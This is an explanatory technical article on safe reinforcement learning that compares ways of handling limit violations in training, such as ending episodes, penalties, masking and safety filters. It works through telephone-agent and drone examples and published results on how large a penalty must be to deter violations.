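# Hard limits and large penalties for safety violations in reinforcement-learning training

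## How reinforcement learning responds to a crossed limit

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use this method for robots, controllers of communication networks and language models. They usually also want the system to stay within limits, such as a maximum force on a joint, a maximum response time or a ban on leaving a test environment. A system that learns by trial will probably cross some of these limits, so its designers have to decide how training responds. Training can end the attempt, subtract some reward, exclude the attempt from the learning, or record the event and continue. The choice affects both what the system learns and what happens to the world while it learns.

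### Policies, returns and advantages

The policy is the learned rule by which the system chooses its next action. It is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to end. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a classic exercise called CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right along a track to keep a pole upright. The policy earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the pole stays up. The exercise also sets limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position, and the episode ends as soon as the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre.

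The total reward of an episode is its return. Counted from a step $t$ partway through, the return is whatever reward is still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the system needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. A discount factor below 1 therefore gives the system a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. Language-model training mostly lacks this incentive. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, one prompt and one completion make up an episode (also called a rollout), a single reward covers the entire completion, and $\gamma$ is 1. A model that takes longer to answer therefore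 loses no reward unless the designers penalize the extra time.

To know whether a reward is good or bad news, the training program needs something to compare it with. One option is a value estimate $V(s)$, a prediction of the return that the policy will collect from situation $s$ onward. The advantage of an action then measures how much better things went than the prediction:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

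Suppose the estimate of future reward is 10 before an action, the action earns 1, and the estimate afterwards is 11. Without discounting, the advantage is 1 + 11 − 10 = 2. Training makes the action more likely in that situation if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Reinforcement learning responds to a crossed limit in small steps. Common algorithms clip each update, which means they stop pushing an action's probability up or down once it has moved by a set fraction, often a fifth. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and university researchers on training a language model for competition mathematics, gives the example of a probability of 0.01, which can rise to about 0.012 before the push stops. By the same arithmetic, a habit with probability 0.9 falls to about 0.72. A system that habitually crosses a limit therefore needs many updates to unlearn the habit, and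 it will keep crossing the limit in the meantime.

### Scoring attempts against each other

Value estimates are expensive for language models, because the network that produces them is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper comparison under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The program samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the group:

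$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and the divisor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. Lambert explains that some later versions drop the divisor because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts score alike.

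When only the final result earns a reward, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. *Dr. MAS* (2026) applies this to teams of language-model agents. Each attempt earns one final reward, and every output by every agent in that attempt gets the resulting score. If an agent does nine things well and one too slowly, all ten get the same score.

Because the scores are relative, a penalty that applies to every attempt cancels out. If all the attempts in a group cross a limit and each loses two points, the mean also drops by two points and no advantage changes. If their rewards were equal to begin with, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* describes this problem for questions that the model always answers correctly. It discards questions on which the attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Penalties for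 crossing a limit can cancel out early in training, when a system may cross the limit on every attempt, leaving no compliant attempts for comparison.

The divisor can cancel out the size of a penalty. Suppose 63 of 64 attempts earn the same reward and the last one loses some reward for crossing a limit. Its advantage is $-\sqrt{63}$, about −7.9, whether it lost a tenth of a point or a hundred points. The size of the penalty does matter a good deal once the other rewards vary.

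### A two-second limit

Take a language-model agent that answers customers' questions for a telephone company. It can look up accounts and reason before it replies, and the company wants every reply within two seconds. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A clock serves as the detector, the device that decides whether a violation has occurred. In training, the agent makes four attempts at the same question:

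- Attempt A gives the right answer in 1.4 seconds.
- Attempt B gives a wrong answer in 1.1 seconds.
- Attempt C gives the right answer in 2.6 seconds.
- Attempt D gives a wrong answer in 1.8 seconds.

Only C is late. Training can respond to it in four ways:

- It can end the episode at the two-second mark, so that the answer never goes out and the learner counts no reward after that point.
- It can let the answer go out and subtract a fixed penalty, say 2 points, so that the learner receives −1 for an answer that would otherwise have earned 1.
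- It can mask the episode, which means leaving it out of the update, so that the learner receives no signal from it at all.
- It can log the event and carry on, so that the learner receives the full reward for a right answer.

The table below shows the advantages when the program subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For masking, the program also leaves C out of the mean.

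| Response to C | A (right, on time) | B (wrong, on time) | C (right, late) | D (wrong, on time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Subtract 2 points | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mask the episode | +0.67 | −0.33 | no update | −0.33 |
| Log only | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If violations are only logged, the late answer gets the same reward as the on-time one. If slow answers tend to be right more often, perhaps because the agent looks more things up, training will make the agent slower and violations more frequent.

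Ending the episode gives C the same reward as a wrong answer because all the reward in this small example comes at the end. In a long conversation with a reward for each solved problem, an agent that is cut off loses whatever reward it would still have received, which may be a lot or almost nothing.

The penalty discourages lateness most strongly here, but it also changes the scores of B and D. It lowers the group mean to 0, the reward for a wrong answer, so this group no longer discourages wrong answers. A penalty of 3 would push the mean below that reward, and training would make quick wrong answers more likely until late answers became rare enough for the mean to recover. A penalty of 0.4 would be too small, because C would still have a positive advantage.

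*DAPO* tested masking, the least obvious of the four responses. Its training runs cut off any answer that exceeded a maximum length and, by default, penalized it. The researchers suspected that this punished sound reasoning merely for being long, giving the model a confusing signal about its reasoning. When they masked the over-long answers instead, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36. They later added a penalty that grows as an answer nears the maximum length, and the score rose from 38 to 41, though by then they had also changed another part of the training. Masking can therefore be the better choice when a cut-off is weak evidence of the quality of the attempt. It is a poor choice when the designers want to prevent the crossing itself, because it removes the reward for crossing but gives the learner no direct reason to stay within the limit.

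### Protecting the world and shaping the policy

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as covering problems in which a system should respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Designers may want a limit to protect the world during training, to shape the final policy, or to do both.

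A 2009 helicopter-control competition, which García and Fernández discuss, shows how much learning a safe policy can differ from staying safe while learning. The agent lost a large amount of reward if it crashed, so a good final policy had to avoid crashing. But the judges looked only at performance after learning, so crashes during learning did not count. They do matter for a real robot that learns while it operates, because each crash can break the machine.

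The telephone agent may practise on simulated customers or learn from live calls. In simulation, a late answer harms nobody, and the limit exists only to improve the finished policy. On live calls, every late answer keeps a person waiting. Subtracting reward afterwards doesn't help that person, even if it improves the policy over the following weeks. Logging helps them only if someone reads the log and intervenes. Ending the episode prevents only what would have happened next, which is useful when a robot arm is pressing too hard on something but less useful to a caller, who now gets silence instead of a late answer.

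In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the difference by training a simulated quadrotor drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The drone could earn up to 1 point at each of 250 control steps for staying close to the path, under limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation. The position limits lay 5% inside the full extent of the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would have crossed them.

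When training counted violations without penalizing them, the drone was outside its limits on 82.8% of training steps. A penalty of 0.1 for each violating step reduced this to 67.0%, and a penalty of 1 reduced it to 74.5%. The researchers also tried a filter, a mechanism outside the policy that predicts where an action will lead and replaces an unsafe action with a similar safe one. When they combined the filter with a penalty for each correction it made and started every episode from a safe position, violations fell to about 0.2% of training steps.

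During training, the filter protected against violations far better than any of the penalties did. But when the researchers switched the filter off for the final test, every version of the drone broke the limits, including those trained with the filter. One of these, trained with a small penalty for the filter's corrections, averaged 212.6 points with the filter on and 11.2 with it off. It had learned to fly with the filter's help and could barely do the task without it. With a penalty a hundred times larger, the average was 210.7 points with the filter on or off, although the results varied much more with it off. Larger penalties for corrections also reduced violations in the unfiltered test but did not eliminate them. They therefore improved the policy's natural compliance, which is how often it stays within a limit when nothing outside it enforces the limit.

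These percentages probably don't generalize well to other systems. They come from one flying task with five training runs per setting, and limits that lie inside the path are a hard test for a penalty because the task reward encourages the drone to cross them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also report that ending episodes at a violation prevented the unfiltered drone from learning the task, so they left that method out of their comparison. They advise keeping the filter on after training, even for a policy that was penalized for every correction.

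## What makes a limit hard

A limit is hard if its designers want no amount of task reward to justify crossing it, and soft if enough reward can outweigh the penalty for crossing it. The telephone company's two-second limit could be either. "Within two seconds" is also ambiguous, because the company might mean the average reply, nearly every reply or every reply. Engineers write these requirements as different formulas, and an agent can meet one while violating another.

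### Averages, probabilities and single steps

Much of the research on limits uses the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task: the possible situations, the actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and the rewards. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$ at each step. The policy has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost, averaged over many episodes, stays at or below a threshold $d$:

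$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare this formula with six others. One of them limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$P(\text{violation at any step}) \le \delta$$

Another applies to every step and makes no allowance for bad luck:

$$P(c_t \le \xi) = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t$$

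Here $\delta$ is the share of episodes that may contain a violation, and $\xi$ is the highest cost that any one step may have. Wachi and colleagues say that requiring certainty usually makes a policy safer but tends to reduce the reward it earns.

Suppose the telephone agent answers in 1 second 95% of the time and in 10 seconds otherwise. Its mean reply time is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 seconds, so it meets a mean limit of two seconds. It would still meet that limit if its slow replies took 21 seconds each. But it fails a 99th-percentile limit of two seconds, which requires 99% of replies to arrive within that time, because only 95% do. It also fails a two-second limit on every reply.

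The company can fix this by instead averaging a cost that is 1 for a late reply and 0 for a punctual one. The expected cost is then the probability that a reply is late, so a threshold of 0.01 is equivalent to the 99th-percentile limit. Training methods built for expected costs can use this threshold directly.

Counting late replies works less well if the company cares about whole conversations. In a conversation of ten replies, this agent is late 0.5 times on average. If the delays are independent, about 40% of conversations contain at least one late reply. If one slow database causes all the delays, every reply may be late in 5% of conversations and none in the rest. The expected count is 0.5 in both cases. According to Wachi and colleagues, the probability of at least one violation is always at most the expected number of violations. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 per conversation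 guarantees that at most 1% of conversations contain a late reply, though it may be much stricter than necessary.

Averaging the probability of safety over steps is too lenient. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this average because ordinary learning algorithms can optimize it, but notes that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for a safe episode. A telephone agent that is on time for 95% of replies gets through only about 60% of ten-reply conversations without a late one, if delays are independent.

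A company can also cap the total waiting time in each conversation and keep track of what remains. If a caller may wait 20 seconds in total and has already waited 12, the next reply must take no more than 8. Wachi and colleagues prove that this cap is equivalent to a limit on each step that shrinks as the total is used up, as long as costs are never negative. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that the policy then needs the remaining waiting time as an input. Without it, the agent can't tell whether it still has time for a ten-second search.

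### Pooling different limits

Averages also hide violations when tasks have different limits. Suppose the company allows 2 seconds for billing questions and 30 seconds for account investigations. An agent that takes 6 seconds on billing questions and 10 seconds on investigations is 4 seconds over the first limit and 20 seconds under the second. If the two kinds of call are equally common, the average overrun is −8 seconds, so the agent passes even though every billing reply is late.

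When a limit applies to the average cost of a model's answers, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" and found it in language-model training (*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*). They used a learned model to assign each answer a cost, which was positive for unsafe answers. If one answer costs −10 and another costs 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. One experiment started with a language model whose average cost was already below the threshold but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit.

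Peng and colleagues replace each negative cost with zero before averaging, so that a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. The two answers now have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 breaks the limit. Training on these costs reduced the number of unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues claim better safety on nearly all prompts, but concede that finding a model that is safe on every prompt may be impossible. "Safe" here means safe according to the cost model, which can be wrong.

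A limit on the overall violation rate can still allow frequent violations in one category. If billing questions make up a tenth of all calls, a 1% limit on late replies across all calls lets the agent be late on 10% of billing questions, as long as it is never late on other calls. The company can prevent this by setting and measuring a separate limit for each kind of call.

### Why a large penalty is still a price

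A policy that maximizes expected return weights a penalty by its probability. If the penalty for a violation is 1,000 points, a shortcut with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one reduces expected return by 0.1 points. The policy should take the shortcut whenever it gains more than that. Multiplying the penalty by ten raises the required gain to 1 point, but a large enough gain still justifies the shortcut. A constraint rules out any policy that exceeds the threshold, however much reward it earns.

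*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues for constraints on practical grounds. Designers who rely on penalties have to guess how large to make them. A penalty that is too large can stop the system from exploring, and one that is too small can permit harm. With a constraint, designers can state the safety requirement directly.

The choice between a hard limit and a large penalty matters little for what Sun and colleagues call a loose constraint, one that the highest-reward policy would satisfy anyway. For example, a simulated robot rewarded for walking forward learns to avoid falling because falling would reduce its reward. With a tight constraint, violating the limit increases the task reward, and the designers have to overcome that incentive.

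In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared several methods on two tight constraints in simulation. A wheeled robot had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of a lane while following a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side. A quadrotor drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres while staying below a 3-metre ceiling. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation and the typical distance from the path, measured sideways for the wheeled robot. Training raises or lowers the adjusted penalty to meet a constraint, and the filter is part of the policy.

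| Method | Robot: safe episodes | Robot: distance | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Adjusted penalty | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Filter | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty produced no violations in the lane, and the drone's worst overshoot was 4 millimetres. A large penalty can therefore yield a policy that almost never crosses the limit, though nothing guarantees this outside the test conditions. The trade-off was that the policy strayed about twice as far from the path as the filtered robot. The adjusted penalty did much worse, although its designers had written the limit as a constraint. A constraint in the formula describes the policy that designers want, but training may not find that policy.

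### What a filter enforces and what the policy learns

In the drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the filter tested each proposed action by simulating the next 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds of flight. It looked for a way to reach a region where a simple backup controller could keep the drone safe from then on, despite any disturbance up to an assumed size. If the proposed action left no such way, the filter made the smallest change that did. In symbols, when the policy proposes $u$, the filter applies

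$$\tilde{u} = \arg\min_{v \,\in\, \text{safe actions}} \|v - u\|^2$$

The filter made each training step about five times slower. But combined with safe starting positions and a penalty for corrections, it kept the drone from useless crashes, and the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass 200 points than in ordinary training.

The training program credited the outcome to the action the policy had proposed, even when the filter had substituted another. A policy can therefore propose a dangerous action, receive the reward for the safe replacement, and become more likely to propose the dangerous action again. This explains how a drone could come to depend on its filter.

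Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a related problem that they call action aliasing. If a robot arm may press with at most 10 newtons, the filter applies 10 whether the policy proposes 12 or 50. The reward is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show the learner that 12 was nearly right. When the filter is treated as part of the environment, the network that estimates future reward has to learn the filter's effect from experience. When the filter is treated as part of the policy, the program can calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the applied one. But above the limit, a small change in the proposed force doesn't change the applied force, so the calculation provides no signal for moving the proposal back toward the safe range.

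Penalizing the correction supplies the missing signal:

$$r'_t = r_t - \alpha \|u_t - \tilde{u}_t\|^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for corrections. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.04 points for proposing 12 newtons and 16 points for proposing 50, so the learner can reduce its penalty by moving toward the limit, and it gets this information before any violation occurs. Markgraf and colleagues report that aliasing does more damage when the filter is part of the policy, but that with suitable extra penalties this arrangement can match or beat the other.

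Later experiments support the combination of filter and penalty. In *CBF-RL* (2025), policies trained with only a filter performed well while it was active and much worse after the researchers removed it. Policies trained with both a filter and a safety term in the reward could still reach their goals without the filter. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero. Adding the filter only after training made all episodes safe, but the drone followed its path 41–45% less accurately than when it had trained with the filter.

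Some researchers see no need for the policy to learn the limit itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that training behind a filter need not reduce the best achievable performance, provided that the same filter stays on in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps one filter throughout, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. This plan is reasonable for a drone whose filter is always running, but riskier if an operator can switch the filter off or if the filter doesn't work. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter protected simulated quadrotors but did not enforce a speed limit on two simulated running robots, because its conditions were so easy to satisfy that it had no effect. Designers should therefore count violations with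 the filter on and test the policy with the filter off in simulation, where a failure harms nobody.

### When some violations are unavoidable

Arguably, no limit is truly hard in a random world. A gust can push a drone through any boundary, and if a telephone company's database freezes for three seconds, no policy can look up an account in two seconds. A training problem that requires compliance with probability 1 then has no solution. Sun and colleagues therefore use never-cross limits only for tasks that the system can complete without any violation.

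A filter's guarantees depend on assumptions about the world. Yun and colleagues assume that they know exactly how the robot responds to each action and that it starts in a state from which it can recover. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume a maximum error in their model of the drone. When they prepared to fly a real drone, the largest error they measured was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the filter's bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. They also let the filter exceed its limits slightly, penalizing any excess, whenever it could find no action that satisfied them. In the noisy simulation they used to train for those flights, violations occurred on 2.7% to 11.9% of steps with the filter, compared with 47.7% for training with neither filter nor penalty.

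A limit on the probability of a violation allows for bad luck, but designers then have to estimate that probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a guarantee for such limits that holds throughout training, with high probability and up to a margin for error. By their formula, for a 1% limit, keeping the sampling error alone in the violation rate within one percentage point, with at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure per update, takes more than 160,000 episodes for each update. After 100 updates, the guarantee holds with at least 90% probability. These are worst-case figures, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone did not meet all the assumptions.

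A limit is hard if no amount of reward can justify exceeding it, even if training can't guarantee that the policy will stay within it. A 1% limit on late replies is hard if no number of correct answers can justify a rate of 2%. A penalty does not set a hard limit, because enough reward can outweigh it, even if the policy has not yet found a violation that earns that much.

An allowance for bad luck creates a loophole. If database failures make 0.4% of replies late, a 1% limit lets the agent send another 0.6% late when slower answers earn more reward. The company can close much of this loophole by setting limits on what the agent controls. For example, it could require the agent to send a holding message whenever a lookup has run for 1.5 seconds. The agent can do this however slow the database is, so the company can require it every time and apply the 1% limit only to the answers.

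## How large a penalty must be

A fixed penalty deters a violation only if it costs the policy more than the violation gains. Suppose a shortcut earns $g$ extra points and causes a violation with probability $p$. If each violation costs $C$ points, the shortcut changes the expected return by $g - pC$. Training therefore discourages the shortcut only if

$$C > \frac{g}{p}$$

Suppose the telephone agent can earn 2 extra points by skipping an identity check, and skipping it exposes a customer's account once in 1,000 calls. To deter this, the penalty for an exposure has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.001 = 2,000 points. If a designer sets it at 100 because an exposure is a hundred times as bad as a wrong answer, the expected penalty is only 0.1 points per call, and the agent still scores higher on average by skipping the check.

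In practice, the required penalty may be higher. The agent loses points only for violations the detector catches, so a detector that misses half of them doubles the required penalty to 4,000. The penalty must also be larger if a full check carries some risk of its own, because skipping the check then adds less risk. For example, if a full check still exposes an account 0.8 times in 1,000 calls, skipping it adds only 0.2 exposures per 1,000, and the penalty has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.0002 = 10,000.

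Designers can also start from a penalty and calculate how much risk it makes worth taking. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash. It then scores better by driving than by standing still, as long as it crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. A commuter who drives 40 kilometres a day would crash every two or three days at that rate. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this method to find the crash rates below which published reward functions would still favour driving. The calculation needs no training run, so designers have little reason to skip it.

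### Harm that arrives later

The rule above compares a gain with a penalty that follows at once. Often the penalty comes later. A car that is going too fast to stop has not yet hit the pedestrian, but no action can now prevent the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a situation irrecoverable and derive a penalty large enough to keep an optimal policy out of it. They start from four premises:

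- The same action in the same situation always has the same result.
- The reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.
- Once a situation is irrecoverable, the violation follows within $H$ steps, whatever the system does.
- After a violation the system is stuck, and it loses $C$ points at every step from then on.

The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns the maximum reward for $H$ steps before the losses begin:

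$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

At worst, the safe action leads to the minimum reward forever, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is better in every case if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

The table shows this for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The last column converts the endless losses into an equivalent single penalty at the moment of the violation, $C/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $C$.

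| Steps until the violation | Penalty per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps to go, an agent can gain at most 9.56 discounted points from an unsafe action. A single penalty of 10.57 points, applied ten steps later, has the same discounted value, so any larger penalty outweighs the gain. With 500 steps to go, discounting reduces the penalty to 0.7% of its face value, and the break-even penalty rises to 15,100 points. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers it to about 650.

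The difference between the last two columns is easy to miss. Many training programs subtract the penalty once and end the episode, so a designer who uses the formula's 0.11 in one of them sets the penalty a hundred times too low.

Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a training method and tested it on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to move forward without touching the ground with its head. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have built the limit into the task reward. The method learns a model of how the robot moves, practises inside that model for ten steps at a time, and recalculates $C$ after every episode from the smallest and largest rewards so far. Over five runs per method, it earned at least as much reward as four existing safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. The same method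 without a penalty learned about as fast but violated the limits more often.

The penalty did not eliminate violations. The proof covers only the optimal policy, and a policy that is still learning may not have found out which actions are unsafe. Thomas and colleagues tried five and ten time steps and chose ten because it worked slightly better. The proof doesn't apply if a robot takes longer than that to fall after it loses its balance.

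Choosing a large enough penalty is harder in random environments. An appendix to the paper sketches a formula for this case, in which $p$ is the level of risk that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, and $q$ is the smallest chance that an unsafe action leads to a violation within $H$ steps. The formula works only if $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $p$. But according to the paper, $q$ can't exceed $p$, so no penalty meets the condition. This happens because the formula compares worst cases. The riskiest safe action may be almost as dangerous as the least risky unsafe one, and a penalty can't reliably separate two actions that carry nearly the same risk.

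### Where the penalty falls

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that a finite threshold exists for deterministic systems if rewards are bounded, failure occurs within some fixed time once it is unavoidable, and the learner finds the exact optimum. With any penalty above that threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable, and earns as much as any safe policy can. In theory, then, designers who can't work out the exact threshold can overshoot it, even tenfold, without doing harm.

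The threshold can be very high, though, because it grows exponentially with the time between the mistake and the failure. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf has a deliberately perverse reward. It loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end of the shelf, but gains 1 point per second while falling off the near edge, and it breaks when it hits the ground. Suppose the robot needs five seconds to cross the shelf, and each second of delay divides the value of a reward by about 2.7. By their formula, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 points if the fall lasts one second, 39 if it lasts three and 295 if it lasts five.

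The threshold also depends on how the designers write the task reward. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simulated satellite that must neither crash into its planet nor drift out of radio range. They tried three rewards:

- The satellite earns 1 point for sitting still at the target distance. Any penalty above zero is then sufficient, because a satellite that is bound to fail can never collect the reward.
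- It earns 1 point whenever it is near the target distance, at any speed. The penalty now has to be 111, since a satellite can collect points while passing through much too fast to save itself.
- It loses 1 point for moving fast and a little more for using its thruster. The penalty has to be 136, because a satellite that could still save itself may have to pay these costs to do so.

None of these rewards looks dangerous. The second and third are hints of the kind engineers add to speed up learning, but each raises the required penalty to more than a hundred times the reward for a step. Before raising a penalty that doesn't work, designers should therefore check whether the task reward reinforces behaviour that leads to the violation.

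Designers can also apply the penalty earlier. When one doomed situation leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalizing the first. In the table above, moving the penalty from 500 steps after the mistake to 10 steps after it cuts the single penalty from 15,100 points to 11. For the telephone agent, this means penalizing the skipped identity check instead of waiting for a stranger to get into the account. A skipped check is also easier to detect and always breaks the rule, so $p$ rises from 0.001 to 1 and the required penalty falls from 2,000 points to 2.

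A filter can supply such an early signal. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, let a backup policy take over whenever the learner proposes an action riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a set margin. The learner treats the takeover as the end of its episode and loses 1 point. They prove that any penalty above zero would keep an optimal policy from triggering the filter, provided the learner always has at least one action that doesn't trigger it. This is because their task rewards are never negative, so a learner that keeps choosing permitted actions gets at least 0, which is better than taking the penalty.

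The result does not hold without that guaranteed way out. A route may earn a lot of reward and then end in a situation where every action triggers the penalty. An optimal policy may still take such a route under any finite penalty, because the earlier reward can outweigh the penalty. Designers who want to rely on small penalties therefore have to make sure the system always has a permitted action, such as stopping, asking for help or sending a holding message.

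Even when the agent has a way out, a larger penalty has some value, because real training stops short of the optimum. Wagener and colleagues show that if a policy's return in training is $\varepsilon$ points below the best possible, removing the filter raises the probability of a violation by at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the penalty. With a shortfall of 0.5 points, a penalty of 1 allows an increase of up to 50 percentage points, and a penalty of 100 limits it to half a percentage point. But a larger penalty also raises their bound on lost task reward. If the best policy would trigger the filter with a probability of 1%, and the discount factor is 0.99, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 increases the part of that bound due to the filter from about 1 point to 2. These figures assume that the shortfall stays fixed, but a penalty of 100 may well make it larger.

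### When the system has little control

The results so far mostly assume a deterministic world. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest sufficient penalty when actions have random results. They consider tasks without discounting in which the episode ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state. A safe policy, in their sense, is one that makes the unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their answer is that the penalty must exceed

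$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards for a step. The diameter $D$ is the longest average episode length under any policy that eventually finishes. The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 if the policy completely determines the outcome and close to 0 if the outcome is almost all luck.

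This is the $g/p$ rule with worst-case values. The numerator is the most task reward that a policy could gain over an episode, and $\kappa$ is the change in risk that comes with that gain. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 per step, and may take 20 steps on average. If it has full control over whether the episode ends safely, the penalty must exceed 1.1 × 20 = 22 points. If its choices shift the chance of a safe ending by only a tenth, the penalty must exceed 220.

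The formula is a useful guide to which factors matter, but it doesn't give an exact threshold. $\kappa$ is the smallest difference between any two policies, so if two routes to the goal are equally safe, $\kappa$ is zero and the required penalty is infinite. The paper's claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe is also false in general. On a grid where every square lies within three steps of a goal worth 1 point, an agent that fully controls its moves and loses 0.1 points per step will avoid the lava even with no penalty for entering it.

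In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues leave out $\kappa$ and have the training program estimate the rest. The program tracks the highest and lowest returns the learner has predicted so far and uses the difference as the penalty. Because the predictions include past penalties, each new violation can reduce the lowest prediction and so increase the penalty, which never decreases.

One test used a small grid with lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty gave a good balance of safety and learning speed. Making the grid more random increased the estimated penalty, as the formula predicts.

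A harder test used a simulated robot that had to drive to a goal among obstacles. Any collision ended the episode and counted as 1 point against the robot. Three established algorithms learned to rush toward the goal and collided often, even though two of them had a collision limit of zero. With the estimated penalty, collisions fell sharply. The robot also collected less reward, partly because the task rewarded every bit of movement toward the goal and detours lost some of that reward.

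### What a very large penalty costs

An enormous penalty does damage in practice, even though in theory it would let designers ignore the threshold. The proofs don't account for this damage because they assume an optimal policy and exact value estimates. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, in which changing the estimate for one situation also changes the estimates for others. They leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety with neural networks, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

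In the lane-keeping comparison by Yun and colleagues, the high penalty kept the robot in its lane but doubled its typical distance from the path, to 1.11 metres. Some of that distance was unavoidable, because the path left the lane. A robot that followed the path wherever it could, and otherwise drove along the edge of the lane, 1.8 metres from the centre, would have had a typical distance of about 0.35 metres. One that never left the centre line would have had a typical distance of 1.77 metres. Most of the high-penalty robot's distance from the path therefore came from caution that the limit did not require.

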